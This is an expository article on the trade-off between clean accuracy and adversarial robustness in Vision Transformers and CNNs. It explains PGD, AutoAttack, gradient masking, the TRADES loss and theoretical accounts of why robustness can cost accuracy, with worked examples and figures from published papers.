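# The trade-off between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in Vision Transformers

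## Vision Transformers, adversarial attacks and how both accuracies are measured

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) reports the effect of training a large Vision Transformer, a kind of image classifier, to resist deliberately altered images. The training lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 99.1% to 94.2%. But under the strongest of the paper's six attacks, the trained model kept 19.6% of its correct answers, while the undefended model kept none.

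Adversarial examples are images that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the model on such images, but it tends to make the model worse on ordinary ones. Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack, with a stated limit on how much the attack can change each image. Attacks and limits differ from paper to paper, which causes most of the difficulty in reading this literature.

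### From patches to class scores

Most early work on adversarial examples used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across an image. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced the CNN with a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, which they changed as little as they could. A Transformer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, as input, so the image must first be turned into a sequence.

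The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into squares $P$ pixels wide, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224 × 224 photograph with 16-pixel patches yields 196 of them, each a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix $E$ maps every patch to a vector of fixed length $D$, the model's width. The model then places one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position embedding to every token, since otherwise nothing would mark which patch came from which corner:

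$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x_p^1E;\ \dots;\ x_p^NE] + E_{pos}$$

A stack of layers follows, each with two blocks. In the self-attention block (MSA), every token produces a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key, after scaling and a softmax (which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one), sets how much of the second token's value flows into the first: $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of a query. Several such computations, the heads, run side by side. The second block is a small two-layer network (MLP) that processes each token separately. Both blocks normalise their input first (LN) and add their output to what came in:

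$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

After the last layer, a linear map turns the class token's final state into one score per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. Some versions pool all the tokens instead of using a class token. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling Vision Transformers* that this choice makes little difference to accuracy.

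A CNN has locality built in, while a ViT lets every patch attend to every other from the first layer and must learn spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs only on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) without strong regularisation, the models scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. The gap closed only with 14 to 300 million training images. Every step from pixel to score in a ViT is also differentiable, as Mahmood and colleagues point out, so anyone who has the weights can compute how a small change to any pixel would change the model's error.

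In names such as ViT-L/16, the letter is the model's size and the number is the patch width. The sizes below come from Zhai and colleagues, except for H, which comes from the original ViT paper.

| Name | Layers | Width | Heads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 12 | 192 | 3 | 5.5M |
| S/16 | 12 | 384 | 6 | 22M |
| B/16 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 86M |
| L/16 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 303M |
| H | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 632M |
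| g/14 | 40 | 1,408 | 16 | 1,011M |
| G/14 | 48 | 1,664 | 16 | 1,843M |

Smaller patches mean more tokens and more computation. At 224 × 224, B/16 needs about four times the arithmetic of B/32, with almost the same number of parameters. The size letters are still in use: *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a video model, comes in L, H and g, with roughly 300 million, 600 million and one billion parameters. But the same letter can refer to models of different sizes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) lists a "ViT-S/16" with 8 layers and 49 million parameters, and a "DeiT-S/16", a ViT trained with a different recipe, with 12 layers and 22 million parameters.

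### Attacks within a budget

Write $g_k(x)$ for the score that a classifier gives class $k$ on image $x$, and suppose it classifies $x$ correctly as $c$. In the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, a valid image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, z) \le \varepsilon.$$

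The distance $d$ and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ make up the threat model. Most work on ViTs uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows eight steps up or down. Some papers write this budget as 8, others as 0.031.

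A linear classifier shows why such a small budget can be enough. If the gap between two class scores is $w \cdot x + b$, changing every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that narrows the gap reduces it by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so even tiny contributions from each can together change the prediction.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as if it were linear in just this way. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ (the quantity that training normally reduces) with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and takes one full step:

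$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

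The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget. For ℓ∞, it clips each value to the interval from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$, and then to the valid range. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, for example, a pixel whose original value is 100 stays between 92 and 108, whatever the gradient. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget so that repeated runs explore different regions.

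AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test suite, removes choices that evaluators can get wrong through carelessness or optimism. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD) that maximise different losses. APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and checks progress at set points. If the loss has not risen often enough, it halves the step and resumes from the best image found so far. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores, from up to 5,000 queries. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) already described AutoAttack as the de facto standard in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*.

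### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because it failed to find one that does. Both cases count as successes for the defence when calculating robust accuracy.

The undefended ViT-L/16 of Mahmood and colleagues scored 56.3% under FGSM, 1.2% under 20-step PGD and 0.0% under APGD, all on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. The adversarially trained version from the opening case scored 49.1% under FGSM, so someone who ran only FGSM would have concluded that the defence made the model less robust.

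*SORA* (2026), a paper on low-compute adversarial training, reports results for a ViT-Small trained against single-step attacks on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. The model scores 45.85% on clean images and 74.16% under FGSM, but 8.22% under ten-step PGD and 7.24% under AutoAttack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, and the FGSM figure therefore cannot be a true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had described a similar failure in CNNs, which can overfit to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and gain no resistance to PGD. The *SORA* experiments suggest that ViTs are less prone to this than ResNet-family CNNs, but evidently not immune.

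PGD can also fail, which Croce and Hein attribute to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the right class, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of the model's decisions. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate and PGD failed. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack's estimate of robust accuracy much more accurate. One of the two APGD versions therefore uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, in which any such constant cancels out. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, all of which predate the ViT, and for 13 of them it cut robust accuracy by more than 10%.

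Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, in which the gradient stops guiding the attacker towards errors that still exist. Mahmood and colleagues checked the attention layers for masking by running an attack that replaces any part of the model that blocks gradients with a differentiable approximation. Shao and colleagues also craft perturbations on one model and try them on another. If these transferred perturbations succeed where direct ones fail, the direct attack had poor gradients.

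Standard tests cannot anticipate every defence. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Evaluators therefore also want an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Mahmood and colleagues tried defending with an ensemble of a ViT-L/16 and a large CNN, hoping that perturbations that fooled one would rarely fool the other. They attacked it by blending the two models' gradients. With equal weights, average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.5%, but the ViT scored 94.9% and the CNN 0.1%, so the blend had in effect attacked only the CNN. When they gave the ViT's gradient a weight of 0.9998, with the same defence and perturbation budget, the ViT's accuracy fell to 27.3% and the CNN's rose to 24.7%, an average of 26.0%.

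### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training asks for weights that make the worst loss within the budget small, on average over the data. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. Nothing in the formula depends on the architecture, and Debenedetti and colleagues apply it to ViTs unchanged.

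In one training step on CIFAR-10, with the settings of Mądry and colleagues, the program draws a batch of labelled images and adds random noise within the budget of 8. It freezes the weights and runs seven PGD steps of size 2, clipping after each. It then computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels and updates the weights by gradient descent. It discards the altered images because each update changes which perturbations hurt the model most. The seven attack steps and one weight update require eight forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, describe the many later variants as changes to parts of this loop, such as the starting noise, the attack, the labels or the loss. Friendly adversarial training, the variant in the opening case, stops the attack soon after the model first gets the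 image wrong. TRADES adds a weighted penalty for predictions that change under attack.

Updating the weights at the attacked image may not reduce the worst-case loss, because a different perturbation could become the worst one. Danskin's theorem guarantees a reduction when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition held for their CNNs, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. A plain ViT meets the differentiability condition because its activation function is smooth, but PGD still only approximates the maximum.

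### Decision boundary and margin

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's top two classes tie. A convenient way to write it starts from the score gap of an image with true class $y$:

$$m(x) = g_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} g_k(x)$$

The gap is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, and where it equals zero the image sits on the boundary between $y$ and some other class. The margin is a distance in pixel space. For a correctly classified image it is

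$$\rho(x) = \min\{\lVert z - x\rVert_\infty : m(z) = 0\},$$

and along a chosen direction $v$ it is the smallest $t > 0$ for which $m(x + tv) = 0$. The margin along any one direction can be much larger than the overall margin, which is the minimum over all of them. A model may tolerate a great deal of random noise and still fail under a tiny perturbation in the right direction.

The score gap is easy to confuse with the margin, but a model can be confident without being robust. Multiplying every score by ten increases the gap tenfold without moving the boundary, so every margin stays the same.

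A correctly classified image is safe at budget $\varepsilon$ if its margin exceeds $\varepsilon$. A successful attack proves that the margin is at most $\varepsilon$, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the margin is larger, because another attack might succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### Which figures can be compared

Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. On the same test images, 50% at 8/255 is therefore a better result than 50% at 4/255, but converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the margins are distributed. Work on ViTs uses budgets including 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On ImageNet, 4/255 was the most studied budget when Debenedetti and colleagues wrote, and 8/255 is common on CIFAR-10.

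Results can seem to contradict each other if the reader ignores the perturbation budget. Shao and colleagues report robust accuracy of up to 59.8% on ImageNet for ViTs without adversarial training, and conclude that ViTs resist attack better than CNNs. Mahmood and colleagues report 0.0% under APGD for every ViT and CNN they tried on ImageNet, and conclude that ViTs offer no extra security. Both used strong attacks. The most likely explanation is that Shao and colleagues tested small perturbations, while Mahmood and colleagues allowed 0.062, about 16/255, which reduced every undefended model's accuracy to zero and left no differences to compare.

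Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, even at a fixed perturbation budget. One adversarially trained CNN from Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, scores 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Two of the ViT-Small models trained on CIFAR-10 in *SORA* score about 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. The drop is much larger for the ViT-L/16 in the opening case, which scores 47.0% under PGD and 19.6% under APGD, so no fixed correction can convert a PGD figure into an AutoAttack figure.

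Papers also differ in which images they use to calculate accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues attack only images that the model classifies correctly, so their robust accuracy of 19.6% corresponds to about 18.5% of all test images, given the model's clean accuracy of 94.2%. For a model with 50% clean accuracy, robust accuracy calculated this way would be twice the figure for all test images. Shao and colleagues measure clean accuracy on the whole ImageNet test set but robust accuracy on 1,000 images. With a sample of that size, chance alone can move a figure near 50% by about three percentage points either way.

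## How moving the decision boundary trades clean accuracy for robustness

A classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already misclassify the original image, or it may classify the original correctly but with the decision boundary so close that a perturbation within the attacker's budget can push the image across. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) expresses this distinction as an equation and uses it to derive a training method that is now widely used.

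### Natural error and boundary error

Suppose a model sorts images into two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and predicts the class from the sign of a score $f(x)$. The model is wrong when $f(x)\,y \le 0$. The natural error $R_{nat}$ is the share of unmodified images that the model gets wrong, or 100% minus clean accuracy. The robust error $R_{rob}$ is the share of images for which the model gets at least one input within $\varepsilon$ of the image wrong.

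Take any image that counts towards the robust error. If the model gets the unmodified image wrong, the image belongs to the natural error. If not, then $f$ has the right sign at $x$ and the wrong sign at some $x'$ within the budget, so the boundary passes within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Zhang and colleagues call the share of such images the boundary error, $R_{bdy}$. No image can fall into both groups, so

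$$R_{rob} = R_{nat} + R_{bdy}.$$

With more than two classes, the argument is the same, except that the predicted class changes instead of the sign. The equation holds for every classifier, ViT or CNN, and every dataset, because it only sorts errors into two groups. The boundary error therefore equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, as long as both are measured on the same images.

Adversarial training raised the natural error of Mahmood and colleagues' ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10 by 4.9 points and lowered its boundary error by about 23.4 points, as measured by the strongest attack. Robust accuracy therefore rose by about 18.5 points. The true fall in boundary error may be smaller, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

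### An island of one class inside another

Changing the decision boundary can convert one kind of error into the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 images lie on a line and an attacker can move each by at most $\varepsilon = 1$. Class A has 44 images at −8, three at −5.5 and three at −4.5. Class B has 46 images at +3 and four at −5, between class A's two smaller groups.

One classifier labels everything left of 0 as class A and everything right of 0 as class B, except for a small island of class B from −5.25 to −4.75. It classifies every image correctly. But the attacker can flip the four class-B images in the island and the six class-A images on either side of it, because all ten are only 0.25 from the island's edges. A second classifier has the same boundary at 0 but no island.

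| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the island | 0% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Without it | 4% | 0% | 4% | 96% | 96% |

Removing the island makes the six class-A images safe. The four class-B images are now misclassified even without an attack, but this doesn't lower robust accuracy, since the attacker could already flip them. They now count toward the natural error instead of the boundary error.

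Widening the island instead would protect the class-B images, but the classifier would have to assign everything from −6 to −4 to class B, including the six class-A images in that range. Natural error would then be 6%, so removing the island is better, and no classifier can get the robust error on these data below 4%. The conflict arises because images of different classes lie less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, which never happens in separated data. It also depends on the budget, since with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the classifier with the island would score 100% on both measures.

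After the removal, the class-A images at −4.5 are 4.5 away from the boundary, though the budget requires only 1. The extra margin does not reduce clean accuracy here because no class-B image lies between those images and the boundary.

### Alternating intervals

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the conflict affects every input. They spread the inputs evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and divide the interval into stripes of width $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives ten stripes. Every input in the first stripe has a negative label, every input in the second has a positive label, and the labels continue to alternate from stripe to stripe.

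The most accurate classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its natural error is 0. But every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that labels every input positive has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0. It gets half the inputs wrong, attacked or not, so its natural error and robust error are both 1/2.

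No classifier can have a lower robust error. Each input in a negative stripe can be paired with the one exactly $\varepsilon$ to its right, which has the opposite label, and the attacker can move either onto the other. A classifier that stays correct on the first input under attack must give the second the same label, which is wrong. It can therefore be correct under attack on at most one input in each pair. For this distribution, the trade-off is a property of the data, and no training method could remove it. Natural photographs may be distributed very differently.

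### Boundary error as boundary length

For two classes, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, rewrote the decomposition in geometric terms. Let $A$ be the region that a classifier assigns to one class. Their result is

$$R_{rob}(A) = R_{nat}(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

where $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$ is the boundary error divided by $\varepsilon$. They call it a perimeter, because a thin band along the boundary holds an amount of data roughly proportional to the boundary's length, weighted by how densely the data lie there. A stretch of boundary through empty space adds nothing. An island among images of the other class adds an edge all the way round, in a place where there are images to attack.

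Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for a family of symmetric, single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. Among classifiers that assign half of the data to each class, one with a straight boundary has the least data near that boundary. Adding bends or islands to the boundary to classify every stray image correctly therefore reduces robustness, at least for such data.

Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, study a modified form of adversarial training that starts from the most accurate classifier and adjusts the boundary in small steps. As the budget shrinks towards zero, these steps approach weighted mean curvature flow, in which each point of the boundary moves faster the more sharply the boundary bends there, with a correction for changes in data density. A small island bends sharply all the way round, so it should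 tend to shrink quickly and vanish under this flow. But the proof concerns idealised two-class classifiers with smooth boundaries, so experiments are needed to test whether a trained network loses its islands in this way.

### The TRADES loss

A training method could minimise $R_{nat} + w\,R_{bdy}$ and let the user choose the weight $w$. In the island example this sum is $10w$ with the island and 4 without it, in percentage points, so the better classifier keeps the island when $w$ is below 0.4 and drops it when $w$ is above. Neither error can serve directly as a training loss, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. TRADES replaces both with smooth quantities:

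$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's class probabilities. The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image with its true label, and stands in for natural error. The second measures how far the model's prediction moves from its prediction on the unmodified image under the perturbation that changes it most. A large change suggests a nearby decision boundary, so reducing this term pushes the boundary away from the data.

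The second term in TRADES contains no label, so it penalises predictions for changing under attack, not for being wrong. It can therefore also use unlabelled images. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues uses a single term, the loss on the attacked image with its true label. Zhang and colleagues argue that this term alone may not capture the trade-off between the two errors.

The weight is $1/\lambda$, which later papers often write as $\beta$. In the striped example, TRADES approaches the classifier that follows the stripes as the weight goes to zero, and the one that always predicts "positive" as the weight goes to infinity.

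In practice each training step begins with a search for the worst perturbation. The search can't start at the image itself, where the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so the program first adds a tiny amount of random noise. It then takes PGD steps that increase the difference between the two predictions, and finally updates the weights on both terms together. The version in *SORA* uses ten steps, a weight of 6 and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its measure of difference:

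$$D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence between the predictions $p$ and $q$ is zero when they agree. Cross-entropy differs from it only by a quantity that doesn't depend on the perturbation, so the same worst-case perturbation maximizes both.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on each of the ten vulnerable images, and 0.2 after the attack. Each image then adds about 0.11 to the first term of the TRADES loss and 1.15 to the second. If the island is removed, and the model gives the four class-B images a probability of 0.1 for their true class with or without the attack, each of them adds 2.30 to the first term and nothing to the second. The six class-A images still add 0.11 each to the first term, but nothing to the second. Removing the island therefore gives a lower total loss once the weight exceeds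 about 0.77. The threshold was 0.4 when we counted errors instead, so the TRADES weight is not the number of natural errors that count as much as one boundary error.

### What happened as the weight rose

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a CNN, on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. They used a budget of 0.031 and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. The table shows eight of the ten settings, and its last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

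| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 10.44% | 51.85% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 12.09% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 14.78% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 16.18% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 17.10% | 32.65% |
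| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28% | 31.08% |

Clean accuracy falls at every step and robust accuracy rises, but the gain in robust accuracy shrinks relative to the loss in clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.18 points. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.39, a gain about as large as the variation that Zhang and colleagues report for each setting. In that last step the boundary error still falls by 1.57 points, but a rise in natural error offsets three quarters of that fall.

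On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a smaller CNN lost far less clean accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, its clean accuracy fell from 99.41% to 99.16% over the same range of weights, while its robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loss was smaller because MNIST is the easier task.

They also trained a larger CNN, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10. Without any defence it reached 95.29% clean accuracy. With TRADES it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at a weight of 1, and 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust at a weight of 6. A comparison model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method reached 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust under the same attack. TRADES at a weight of 1 was better on both measures, so the older method had not reached the best trade-off the data allow. TRADES has not reached it either, since *Fundamental Novel Consistency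 Theory* (2025) reports that another family of losses, with its own theoretical guarantees, gives better robustness and substantially higher clean accuracy than TRADES on several image datasets.

All the TRADES figures above come from PGD. Croce and Hein tested the WRN-34-10 trained with weight 6 using AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 53.08%, compared with the 56.43% that Zhang and colleagues had reported under their strongest PGD attack. The boundary error is therefore at least 31.8%, rather than 28.5%.

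At low weights the discrepancy can be much larger. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Their averages over three runs, with a learning rate that decreased during training, were:

| Weight | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
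| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

A weight of 1 produces a model with hardly any robustness to AutoAttack, although PGD alone would favor it because clean accuracy rises seven points with almost no measured loss of robustness. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, which they found to be more likely with small batches and high learning rates.

On CIFAR-10 the problem was rarer, affecting one run in six at a weight of 1 and none at 3 or 6. In their sweep, Zhang and colleagues used smaller batches and weights as low as 0.1, so some of their robust accuracies at low weights may be too high. If so, raising the weight increased robust accuracy by more than the table shows, and the direction of the trade-off doesn't change.

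### What the bound guarantees

The theory behind TRADES is an upper bound on the robust error for two classes. Let $R^*_{nat}$ be the lowest natural error that any classifier could achieve. Let $\varphi$ be a surrogate loss, a smooth or at least tractable substitute for counting errors, with average $R_\varphi(f)$ on unmodified images and lowest possible average $R^*_\varphi$. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any $\lambda > 0$,

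$$R_{rob}(f) - R^*_{nat} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f) - R^*_\varphi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert X'-X\rVert \le \varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate loss into excess natural error. It exists when the surrogate is classification-calibrated, meaning that a score favoring the less likely label always has a higher expected loss than the best available score. For the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\alpha)$, the function returns its input unchanged.

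The proof splits the robust error into natural error and boundary error. An older result on calibrated losses bounds the natural part. For the boundary part, the proof counts every image within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, including those the model misclassifies. Each such image has a perturbed version $X'$ on which $f$ has the opposite sign, so the product $f(X')f(X)$ is negative and the surrogate loss is at least 1. Dividing the product by $\lambda$ doesn't change its sign, so the bound holds for every $\lambda$ and can't be used to choose one.

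If training makes both terms on the right small, the robust error must be close to the best possible natural error. This guarantee is weaker in practice. Zhang and colleagues' implementation of TRADES leaves out $\psi^{-1}$, moves $1/\lambda$ outside the loss, extends the formula to many classes and uses PGD for the maximum. They describe the last two changes as heuristics. Because PGD only approximates the maximum, the computed value may be too low to serve as an upper bound.

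They checked the bound on a small CNN that separates the digits 1 and 3. The bound exceeded the true value by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the robust error itself was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

A second theorem shows that no better bound of this kind can hold for all distributions, because in some cases the two sides come arbitrarily close. The proof uses an example with two possible inputs, both more likely positive than negative, and a classifier that predicts "negative" everywhere. All of this classifier's avoidable error is natural error. A classifier that predicts "positive" everywhere would be as accurate as possible and perfectly robust, so the example involves no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

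The bound also doesn't imply that real images force a trade-off. A classifier that made both terms zero would be robust and as accurate as possible. No classifier can do this on the striped data, but that is because of the stripes. In the weight sweep, clean accuracy fell for two CNNs trained with this loss, and some of that drop could come from the loss, the network or the amount of training data. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, cites several theoretical works that cast doubt on whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy.

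*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) limits how far the boundary has to move between the most accurate two-class classifier and the most robust one, when the classifier may be any region. For a fixed, well-behaved distribution, the distance between the two regions is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth enough. The most robust classifier must therefore keep any island in the most accurate one once the budget is small enough, as in the invented example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. This does not apply to the striped data, because the result assumes a fixed distribution and the stripes narrow along with the budget.

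The result is hard to turn into numbers for image classifiers. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. To extend the guarantee to a finite training set, the proof requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input values, far more than any real dataset contains. The theorem also describes how far the boundary moves, but the loss of clean accuracy depends on how many images lie in the space it crosses.

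## Whether the data make the loss of accuracy unavoidable

On the striped data, no training method can avoid the trade-off, because the attacker can move any input into the other class. Researchers disagree about whether photographs are similar. If they are, adversarial training will reduce clean accuracy however good it becomes. If they aren't, the loss comes from the training methods or from a shortage of data, and could in principle disappear.

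### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument for an inherent conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their data are artificial. Each example has a label $y$, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a first feature that equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are noisy. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1, whose centre lies a small distance $\eta$ from zero on the side of the label:

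$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

With $p = 0.95$ and 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.04$, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy, while a single weak feature is barely better than chance. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is four standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on that average.

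An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta = 0.08$ can shift the mean of every weak feature of a positive example from +0.04 to −0.04. The weak features then look exactly like those of a negative example, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, hardly changes.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this affects every classifier, not only the one that takes the average. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy at a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

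$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. This is because the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in 5% of clean examples, and in those it is wrong. After the attack, 95% of examples have this same disagreement, but the strong feature is right. A classifier with 1% clean error can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements, so under attack it is right in at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19%.

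In this model, adversarial training makes a linear classifier stop using the weak features, and the classifier reaches 95% accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs. Robustness requires this loss of clean accuracy, and more data can't recover it, because a larger sample only makes the weak features' value clearer.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such weak but useful features in real photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes, it is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

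$$\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful on clean images but not robustly useful.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tests whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes. The researchers picked a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new class as its label. A dog in the new training set still looks like a dog to a person, but its label may be "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set. If the perturbations contained no information about the classes, the network should have scored about 10%, the level of chance. It scored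 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images.

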